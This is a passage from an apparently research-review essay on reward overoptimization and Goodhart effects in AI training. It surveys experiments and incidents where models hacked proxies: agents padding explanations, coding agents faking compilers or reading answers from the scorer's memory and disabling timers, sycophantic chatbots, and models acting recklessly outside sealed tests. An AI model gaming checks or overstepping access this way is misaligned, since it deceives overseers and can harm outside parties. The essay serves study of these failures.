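At 1 nat the two curves coincide, and at 4 nats they differ by only 7%. By 403 nats, one model is at its best and the other has lost everything it gained. (The formula is least reliable at very small distances, as Gao and colleagues point out, because its slope there is infinite.)

Early measurements of the true goal can show that a proxy is imperfect long before the imperfection does any harm, but they are much less useful for predicting how much optimization it takes for the harm to begin. This assumes that the proxy has no isolated defect that only stronger optimization would reach.

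### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train a language model without a separate reward model. They use pairs of answers that people have ranked, and make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries.

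The win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, much as the gold scores had. Many of the loosely constrained models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, but the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

A model trained in this way also serves as its own reward model, so a larger model has a better proxy. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that larger proxies withstand more optimization. This result therefore only appears to conflict with the finding that model size made no difference to overoptimization.

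Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of how these methods can go wrong. Suppose a dataset contains two contradictory rankings, one placing answer A above B and the other placing B above A, and no ranking of a third answer, C. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B fits the data perfectly well, and so does one that almost always answers C. Training may drift towards C because nothing in the data marks it as bad.

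The reinforcement-learning and best-of-n curves both described the win rates well. The choice between them hardly matters when the data cover the whole rise and fall, but when fitted only to the beginning, they can predict very different peaks. If the gold score is 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.54 at 4 nats, the reinforcement-learning curve puts the peak at 55 nats and the best-of-n curve puts it at 7.

### Replications on newer models

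*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The study varied M, the number of comparisons each proxy was trained on, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. That score grew roughly with the square root of log M, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well.

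They also derive this growth from a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved K nats, guided by M comparisons, can then gain at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. Between the smallest and largest datasets, M rose 500-fold, but that adds at most about 6 nats to the useful range. (The limit concerns what can be gained. It doesn't imply that the true score must fall beyond that point.)

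Several developers now use language models as judges in place of reward models that output a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on such judges' choices between pairs of stories. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the judge that answered directly reached a higher peak score from the gold-standard judge.

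Policies also lost more rating points after their peaks under the reasoning judges, 130 on average compared with 60 under the other judges. A proxy's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization it will withstand. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

Under the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The two smallest were still near their best at the end of the run, around step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. The apparent conflict with the earlier result on policy size may arise because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps while Gao and colleagues measured KL, and a larger policy may move further in KL with each step. The 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak of the four,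 and under the simpler judges larger policies kept doing better.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found no such effect of size in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers for comparison. With a weak checker, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. On an independent medical test, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with a strong checker was still improving at the end.

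The criteria for which a model has just begun to receive credit indicate what training is teaching it. In medicine under the weak checker, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Under the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training made the weak checker's errors more common but hardly changed their kinds. From the start, the checker accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. This is encouraging for forecasting failures, because a weakly optimized model already showed these errors at a high rate. It also makes it doubtful that this decline is a case of extremal Goodhart, since the proxy was never reliable on such answers.

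### Rewards that a program can check

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests flawed automatic checks in a task where the true score can be computed exactly. To explain why a security policy allows or blocks a request, a model with 4 billion parameters had to cite the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features sufficient for each decision and score the model's explanation against those sets.

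The model improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 when trained on the exact score. Arunkumar and colleagues then replaced the exact score with flawed versions. One gave credit to an explanation if the features it cited were enough to determine the decision, even if it also cited irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features where three mattered. Its proxy score reached 0.940 while its exact score fell to 0.667.

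Another flawed proxy checked only whether the decision was right. The true score stayed close to its starting value, at 0.714, because there was hardly any optimization. Nearly every answer already had the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Many pass/fail rewards on easy tasks may look safe for the same reason.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each proxy gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The rate was 21% for the proxy that led to padding and 50% for the one that checked only decisions. This rate, the direction of the proxy's errors, and a short trial of how quickly its reward saturates together predicted which kind of failure would follow, but did not reliably predict how severe it would be. The padding proxy did damage in all ten repeat runs with different models and software,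 but the amount varied.

Without a separate measure of the true goal, a training record may be compatible with opposite conclusions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, constructs three versions of the truth that all fit the same record of accepted and rejected answers. Acceptance rises identically in all three, but correctness rises in two and eventually falls in the third.

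Whether training amplifies a checker's mistake seems to depend partly on how many prompts the same mistake can be exploited on. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that hacking increased with the number of prompts whose checkers would accept the same wrong answer. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so that success on one prompt could not teach the model to try the same answer on another. Roughly, training favours a wrong answer if it passes more often than the model's answers usually do. A wrong answer that only a few checkers accept may therefore stay rare under training that would quickly spread one that they all accept.

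### Longer searches by agents

Results are less uniform for agents that act in the world. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-n to robot controllers, using an imperfect model to predict how well each candidate action will turn out. In one group of safety tasks, the robot completed 82% of attempts safely with 30 candidates but only 70% with 75. By the usual formula, this increase in candidates raises the KL divergence from 2.4 to 3.3 nats, so performance can start to fall after quite mild selection.

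But that group was among those chosen because they showed the effect. Over all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect predictor. Selection with the flawed proxy therefore achieved about half of the possible gain and did no net harm. Someone looking only at the average would miss the tasks in which more selection was dangerous.

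*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap between visible and hidden scores did not close as the agents refined their programs over many steps. For some agents it grew late in the search, and the largest gaps often grew too.

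In the starkest case, an agent was writing a compiler. An early version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later found a program that only looked up stored outputs for the visible tests, and selected it because it passed 97% of them, although it passed none of the hidden tests. This is reward hacking by a crude shortcut, but it also shows a stronger search replacing a genuine compiler with a worthless program.

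Such cases were rare. A growing gap is weaker evidence than a falling true score because the gap can widen while the program improves, as when the visible score rises by ten points and the hidden score by five. Zhao and colleagues report the gap at each step, so their results show that longer search doesn't fix the problem, but not that it usually makes programs worse.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Its agents spent up to 72 hours building models for 30 machine-learning competitions. Earlier researchers had seen such agents get worse with time and blamed overfitting, in which an agent tunes its work to the quirks of the data used for checking. The pattern reappeared when the agents reported their own scores on data splits they chose. Results peaked early and then stagnated, and the average rank was at the 57th percentile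 after 24 hours and the 56th after 72.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then fixed the test data in advance, hid the answers and scored every candidate the same way. The decline disappeared, and the agents rose from the 72nd percentile at 24 hours to the 76th at 72 hours. Picking the final model with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as picking it with fresh data. They conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, but expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

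The theory of tails offers a plausible explanation. A score averaged over many test examples has small, nearly normal errors. With 10,000 examples, the random error in a model's measured accuracy is about half a percentage point, and the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 1.6 points above its true accuracy. Selection against such a proxy should keep helping for a long time. A bug in a scoring script can cause a much larger error. In some runs with self-reported scores, a faulty script awarded a perfect score whatever the data, and the search made no further progress. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also starts from the observation that research agents' validation scores stay close to their true performance, and links this to compression.

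### What a synthetic gold standard cannot show

A gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that errors in different reward models may be correlated. Correlated errors make overoptimization look milder than it is. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true value, an error shared with the gold model, and an error unique to the proxy, all three independent and normal with equal variances. Selecting answers that score 3 points higher on the proxy then raises the gold score by 2 points on average, but the true value by only 1.

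The newer experiments show signs of this. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line at the checkpoint the gold judge rated highest. The gold judge had agreed with Reddit voters on 79% of human-written pairs, but nobody had checked it on stories like these. When a different, larger model compared the policies from the two kinds of judge, the simpler judges' advantage shrank to 42 wins in 80, which is not a clear advantage.

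Mahmoud and colleagues found a larger discrepancy. With the strong checker, the panel's score followed the training reward closely and never declined. But when strong judges compared whole answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Scoring against the criteria did not reveal this failure because they left out the standard on which the trained model did worse.

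Exact scores like those for security policies avoid the problem, but they can be computed only for sufficiently narrow tasks. In the gold-model experiments, every model could only write an answer and could not alter the gold model, acquire resources or affect what it would see next. The resulting curves describe what happens as selection among written answers becomes stricter, but they don't account for an optimizer whose set of possible actions also grows.

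## Experiments that compare weaker and stronger agents

The gold-model experiments varied optimization strength and mostly kept the agent the same. Other researchers vary the agent's capability, either by training models of different sizes or by giving the same tasks to a range of released models. These experiments are more relevant to predicting what next year's agents will do, but their results are harder to interpret because capability and optimization strength are different variables. A more capable agent may push the proxy higher, or it may reach the same score by doing the task properly, and which of these happened can't be determined from model size alone. When Gao and colleagues measured both variables, the size of the policy hardly changed how severely it overoptimized.

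### Sudden failures in larger policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated settings: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each faulty in a known way, and measured the true reward separately. They varied the range of policies an agent could effectively search, mainly by using neural networks whose sizes differed by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the setting.

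For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell abruptly at the size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

In one of the four, a computer-controlled car has to merge onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true goal includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed instead. Small policies learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp. The highway traffic kept its speed, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

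A made-up example shows why average speed can fail as a proxy for travel time. Suppose 20 cars are on a highway and another is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other 20 travel at 25, and the average speed is 23.8. The stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, but its travel time can grow without limit. Over a kilometre, each car takes 50 seconds if the waiting car merges. If it doesn't, the average travel time exceeds 50 seconds once that car has waited for more than about four minutes. Average speed is a good proxy for travel time when all the cars move at similar speeds, but it fails when one car's speed approaches zero. The smaller policies didn't bring cars that close to a stop.

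The epidemic example was less drastic. The proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular. In the insulin example, the decline was gradual. Larger policies lowered the patient's health risk by using more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved.

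The other four proxies did no harm at any network size. One of them rewarded the *Riverraid* agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely. The result can also depend on whether one measures strength by network size or by length of training. A *Riverraid* proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a proxy with the same fault, the true reward rose and then fell.

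Excluding insulin, four proxies never harmed the true reward and four harmed it suddenly, with little warning. Small policies behaved acceptably in both groups, so their good behaviour had a likelihood ratio close to one and gave little evidence about which proxies would cause harm. Checking whether proxy and true reward usually rise together would have caught the merging example, where the correlation was negative. In most of the other cases the correlation was clearly positive, even when the true reward later fell.

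Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted smaller policy. No measure worked everywhere. The one that did best on the epidemic task scored a bad policy as more distant than a good one 88% of the time, but only 57% of the time on one of the traffic proxies. Chance is 50%.

Pan and colleagues chose these proxies for their faults, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Their networks were also small and trained from scratch, without the habits from human text that restrain a language model. The experiments show that stronger agents can suddenly fail where weaker ones behaved well, but not how often to expect this.

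### Opposite trends in language models

In 2026, several groups compared language models of different strengths, and they disagree about whether stronger models hack more.

SpecBench scores coding agents on visible and hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, though it never reached zero. They measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly the share of hidden tests that a model failed. The trend therefore shows little more than that stronger models write better programs.

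Most of the failures fit this reading. In a typical failure, an agent building a database wrote separate code for each kind of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combined the queries. A weak programmer could produce the same result without any tendency to exploit tests.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. If developers give stronger agents longer programs to write, the two trends push the gap in opposite directions.

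Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, give better evidence that scale helps, because they trained four sizes of one model family on the same faulty rewards. The models were given an image and a question and had to answer or refuse. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. A better reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model from the same family judged which outputs were reward hacking.

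| Parameters | Hacking under the cruder reward | Hacking under the better reward | Outputs worse than before training, better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Hacking fell with model size under both rewards, but much of it remained. At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with the cruder reward still made 54.9% of outputs worse. In both the smallest and largest models, hacking was also more common among outputs whose proxy score had risen in training, so the training was creating new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

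Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the opposite trend. They trained coding models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that a model could defeat in three ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests served as the true goal. After the same training, the hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

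Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. With each doubling in size, the odds of hacking roughly tripled between the first two models and doubled between the second and third. A smooth curve would also fit those figures. Either way, a developer who tested only the smallest model would have seen little hacking.

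In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao also trained models on a faulty reward, using text versions of grid worlds designed in 2017 to study AI safety. The models ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, every model scored so badly that there was no gap between the observed reward and the hidden reward that measured the true goal. After training, a gap appeared at every size. In a boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned them about 22 points of observed reward and almost none of the hidden reward for completing laps.

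In another grid, a shortcut carries a penalty that the agent observes only when a supervisor is present. The smallest models ended with almost no hidden reward, the measure of the true goal. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points of observed reward and 10 of hidden reward, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The gap was about 15 points for both models, but the larger one did much better on the true goal. Its training stopped before it had fully converged, so its final scores are uncertain.

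Among released models, capability and hacking seem only weakly related. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a file containing the answer, and automatically recorded when an agent used one. Across twelve models, the correlation between how often a model hacked and how often it won without hacking was 0.33. Without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player, the correlation falls to 0.08. Gemma hacked in 9% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest player, hacked in 9.5%.

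A single average can also obscure large differences between types of hack. GPT-5.4 never read a planted answer but exploited planted bugs in 28% of trials, and GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of trials. Roth and colleagues ran only five trials per game and counted any reading of a planted file as a hack, even if the agent opened it out of curiosity.

### Why the trends disagree

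A more capable agent may understand better what people want, which should reduce hacking. It may also be better at finding loopholes, and people may give it harder tasks, both of which should increase hacking. A single score on a general benchmark such as MMLU doesn't separate these effects.

The share of exploits among passing attempts depends on how often exploits and legitimate solutions each succeed, as in the earlier example of an agent that either fixes a bug or deletes the failing test. The invented figures below show what happens when agents also differ in ability.

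| Agent and task | Attempts that pass honestly | Attempts that pass by an exploit | Exploits among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, easy task | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Stronger agent, easy task | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Stronger agent with more skill at exploits, easy task | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Stronger agent, very hard task | 0.5% | 2% | 80% |

In the second row, the stronger agent finds exploits twice as often as the weaker one but looks safer because its honest work has improved more. In the last row, the same agent mostly cheats, although its skill at finding exploits is unchanged.

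Roth and colleagues varied task difficulty. They cut the number of guesses allowed in the word game *Wordle* from six to two, and made two puzzles harder, one by adding disks and the other by shuffling the tiles more. Hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five models they tested, but fell when they made the answer file harder to find. Two models read the file every time the instructions gave its location and never otherwise, so their not hacking when the file was harder to find showed only that they had not found it.

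*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives similar evidence from training. On medium and hard problems, two small models went back to hacking after a period of honest work. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini stayed honest, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of them, returned to hacking. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to training brought the hacking back sooner in both models. The return to hacking depended on how much reward honest work could earn, which depends on both the agent and the task.

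Comparisons between different companies' models are especially hard to interpret. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports that more capable models generally cheated more on coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, with GPT-5 cheating 54% of the time on one set of them. But the newer, more capable Claude models it tested cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Because the models also differ in their training, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer any general effect of scale from such rates.

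Researchers can separate capability from optimization somewhat better by comparing a model with the model it was trained from. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs, in which the later model had received reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions more often, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate of exploitation quadrupled in coding tasks, which resemble the training, and rose by 43% in other tasks.

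The two models in each pair share a starting point, so size and pretraining can't explain the difference. But the training also improved the models' abilities. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to be able to hack them. Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

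Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest comparison in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They asked models to find a rule that explains why some toy trains go east and others west. A model could cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name, which a simple checker would accept. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the simple checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains first, so that a list of names would fail. Only the copy trained with the simple checker learned to cheat, and it did so partway through training.

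No such cheating appeared in any released model that had not been trained on automatically checked answers. GPT-5-mini, which had been trained this way, cheated 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 at high. If capability alone caused the cheating, both copies in the training experiment should have learned it. A more capable model may exploit a checker more readily, but only if the checker is faulty.

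### How far up the proxy these agents went

Most of these experiments show ordinary reward hacking rather than extremal Goodhart. The game experiments test whether an agent uses a planted shortcut, and the coding proxies max out at 100% of tests passed, which a correct program also achieves. An agent that cheats to get that score has not reached a range of proxy values where good outcomes no longer occur.

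The boat race is even further from extremal Goodhart. Çağatan and Zhao put the highest possible observed reward at about 50, more than twice what the models got from looping back and forth. Completing laps would have raised both the observed reward and the true reward. The models failed because they settled on the first behavior that gave them reward and stopped exploring, so a stronger optimizer might have done better on the true goal.

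Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 for anything else, so a model that maximized it would refuse every question. The effect of size depended on the training algorithm. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67% to 46% with one algorithm, stayed at 67–68% with a second, and stayed between 48% and 53% with a third. So the improvement with scale under the milder rewards doesn't hold for larger models in general. But this reward was bad by design, so it can't show at what point a reasonable proxy would fail.

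SpecBench's fake compiler, which only looked up stored outputs, is closer to extremal Goodhart. Hardly any programmer would write such a program, so it lay far outside the range where passing tests is good evidence of a working compiler, even though its score was not extreme. The merging example is closer still, because the larger policies raised average speed by entering a region where speed no longer tracked travel time.

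Even the evidence from Pan and colleagues is mixed on this point. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. More testing for infection in the epidemic had a similar but smaller effect.

A lower hacking rate in larger models is therefore weak evidence about extremal Goodhart. For stronger evidence, researchers would need to compare small and large models at the same proxy score or KL divergence, and then optimize both further.

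### What a trend across models can predict

A falling trend does justify some prediction about a slightly larger model with the same proxy, training and kind of task. If we fit a line to the log-odds of hacking in Yao and colleagues' results for models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it predicts a rate of about 7% at 32 billion under either reward. The actual rates were 18.3% and 11.9%. The extrapolation was right about the direction but underestimated the rates by factors of about 2.5 and 1.6, only two doublings in model size beyond the data.

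A threshold would cause a much larger error. The trend among small traffic policies describes how well they merge, but the larger policies stopped the car instead. More measurements of merging would have made the trend more precise without showing the policy size at which this change occurs. Four model sizes also give only three increases in size. Even if none of them crosses a threshold, the exact 95% upper limit on the chance that the next increase will cross one is 63%.

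Researchers may be able to anticipate some thresholds by measuring more than the hack rate. During training, Beigi and colleagues regularly asked their 14-billion-parameter model whether given programs were correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept them, and how a wrong program might pass. The model got better at these questions about 40 training steps before it began to hack regularly. Among versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did well on the questions hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that did badly.

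The true score gave a warning too. It peaked near step 100 and began to fall, while regular hacking began around step 164.

The questions were also informative after a change in the reward suppressed the hacking. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already hacking to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its answers to the questions hardly changed. After they switched it back, it was hacking regularly within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This model's low hack rate under the complete tests was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave under a flawed proxy.

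This method forecasts a model's own later behaviour, but the forecast may not carry over to a larger model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did badly on the questions and seldom hacked. Both results looked reassuring, but neither would have predicted that a model about five times larger would hack almost half the time.

Examining the proxy may be more useful for anticipating a stronger agent's failures than examining the weak agent. In the merging example, an engineer could have worked out before training any policy that a stopped car raises average speed. This method catches only failures that someone thinks to check for, but it doesn't depend on a weak agent finding them first.

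## What deployed and frontier systems have shown

No well-documented failure of a deployed AI system is a clear case of extremal Goodhart, though two come close. The public record therefore fits fairly well with the premise that today's systems seldom show it. But the record is a weak test of that premise because developers, unlike Gao and colleagues in their experiments, almost never publish a proxy score together with a separate measurement of the true goal.

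Four cases from 2025 and 2026 fit the definition of extremal Goodhart to different degrees.

| Case | Was the proxy a good guide before? | Did extreme values break the link? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery (2025) | Mostly | Possibly, but OpenAI had also changed the proxy |
| Models that gamed METR's scoring (2025) | Yes | No, tampering broke it and produced the extreme scores |
| OpenAI models' fixation on goblins (2026) | Mostly | Possibly |
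| Reckless conduct in security tests (2026) | Yes, in sealed environments | No |

### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

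OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

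This could be extremal Goodhart, since a little warmth both pleases and helps people, but a lot of it may keep pleasing them after it stops helping. OpenAI's first account fits that reading because it describes supportiveness as a good quality with unintended side effects.

A change in the weights could have done the same damage without any harder optimization. Suppose that an amount *f* of flattery raises the thumbs signal by 2f and lowers the primary signal by f². If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the amount of flattery that maximizes the weighted sum is w/(1 − w). Raising w from 10% to 50% increases that amount ninefold, from 0.11 to 1. OpenAI's explanation points mainly to this mechanism, but it gives no reward scores or KL divergence, so outsiders can't tell how much extreme values contributed.

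Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training, so the trial shared an error with the proxy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and their judgment was the measurement closest to the true goal. OpenAI launched anyway because the numbers were good, and someone who saw only those numbers would have concluded that there was no problem.

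### Scores too good to be true

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got "impossibly high scores" on programming tasks. In one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

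Measured speed is a good guide to real speed among programs that don't tamper with the measurement. A score higher than the hardware allows can only be an error, so on a literal reading, measured speed stopped tracking real speed at extreme values. But the tampering caused the extreme scores, and it also occurred without them. METR first examined runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three affected groups of tasks. Its second search found far more attempts to cheat, because many had failed and earned nothing. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this is closest to causal Goodhart, like the coach who puts the team in high heels.

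METR's results also don't show what strong optimization does to a score. The models receive no reward from METR's tests, and METR thinks they learned to cheat while training on similar tasks. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may have made it easier to find ways to cheat. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that it ran them with different supporting software.

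METR's evidence also suggests that a model may exploit a bad proxy even when it understands what people want. After o3 proposed the graphics-chip cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, asking it in advance not to cheat made almost no difference.

### Goblins

The closest comparable case from 2026 is sillier. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar answers that didn't. As MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts, models trained with it learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several models became fixated on the subject. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI.)

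Ordinary answers seldom mention goblins, so the reward model could have scored them accurately despite rewarding such mentions. Optimization then made the mentions common, which turned a negligible error into a noticeable one. This resembles model insufficiency, in which a term too small to notice in the ordinary range dominates at more extreme values. But the reward model may instead have added a fixed bonus for goblins, which would distort every comparison by the same amount, at high scores and low ones. In that case, training only amplified an ordinary bias. Published scores would help decide between these interpretations.

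The feedback loop matters because small changes can accumulate across generations of models. If 0.1% of a model's answers mention creatures, and the odds triple with each generation, the share reaches about 20% after five generations. Each generation is within 0.08 nats of the one before it, so a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see very little change.

### Recklessness in security tests

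In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a sealed environment, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless, meaning they kept trying to complete the assigned task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they were pursuing any other goal.

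This partly resembles extremal Goodhart. In a sealed environment, completing the exercise is a good proxy for acceptable conduct, because hardly anything the model does there can hurt anyone. Outside it, the proxy leaves out other people's interests. But these tests have no extreme scores, since the model either completes the exercise or doesn't, and human error, rather than selection for a higher score, opened the environment.

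The incidents better fit Arbital's "more options, more problems". The models had more options than the test's designers intended, and some of the extra options completed the task at other people's expense. That makes the case relevant to predictions about stronger agents, even though it isn't extremal Goodhart. Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe, and they had never included the combination of circumstances in which the incidents occurred.

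### Strong search with a nearly exact proxy

In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical work produced by a powerful search against a much better proxy. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that the manuscripts concerned 372 problems and came from an internal OpenAI model. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI estimates that each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

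The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language in which a small, trusted program verifies that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean's verdict is a nearly exact proxy for whether a proof is valid.

How exact a proxy must be depends on how rare success is. If a fraction p of attempts are valid and the checker accepts an invalid attempt with probability e, the share of accepted proofs that are valid is

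p / [ p + (1 − p)e ],

assuming that it accepts every valid one. The error rates below are invented.

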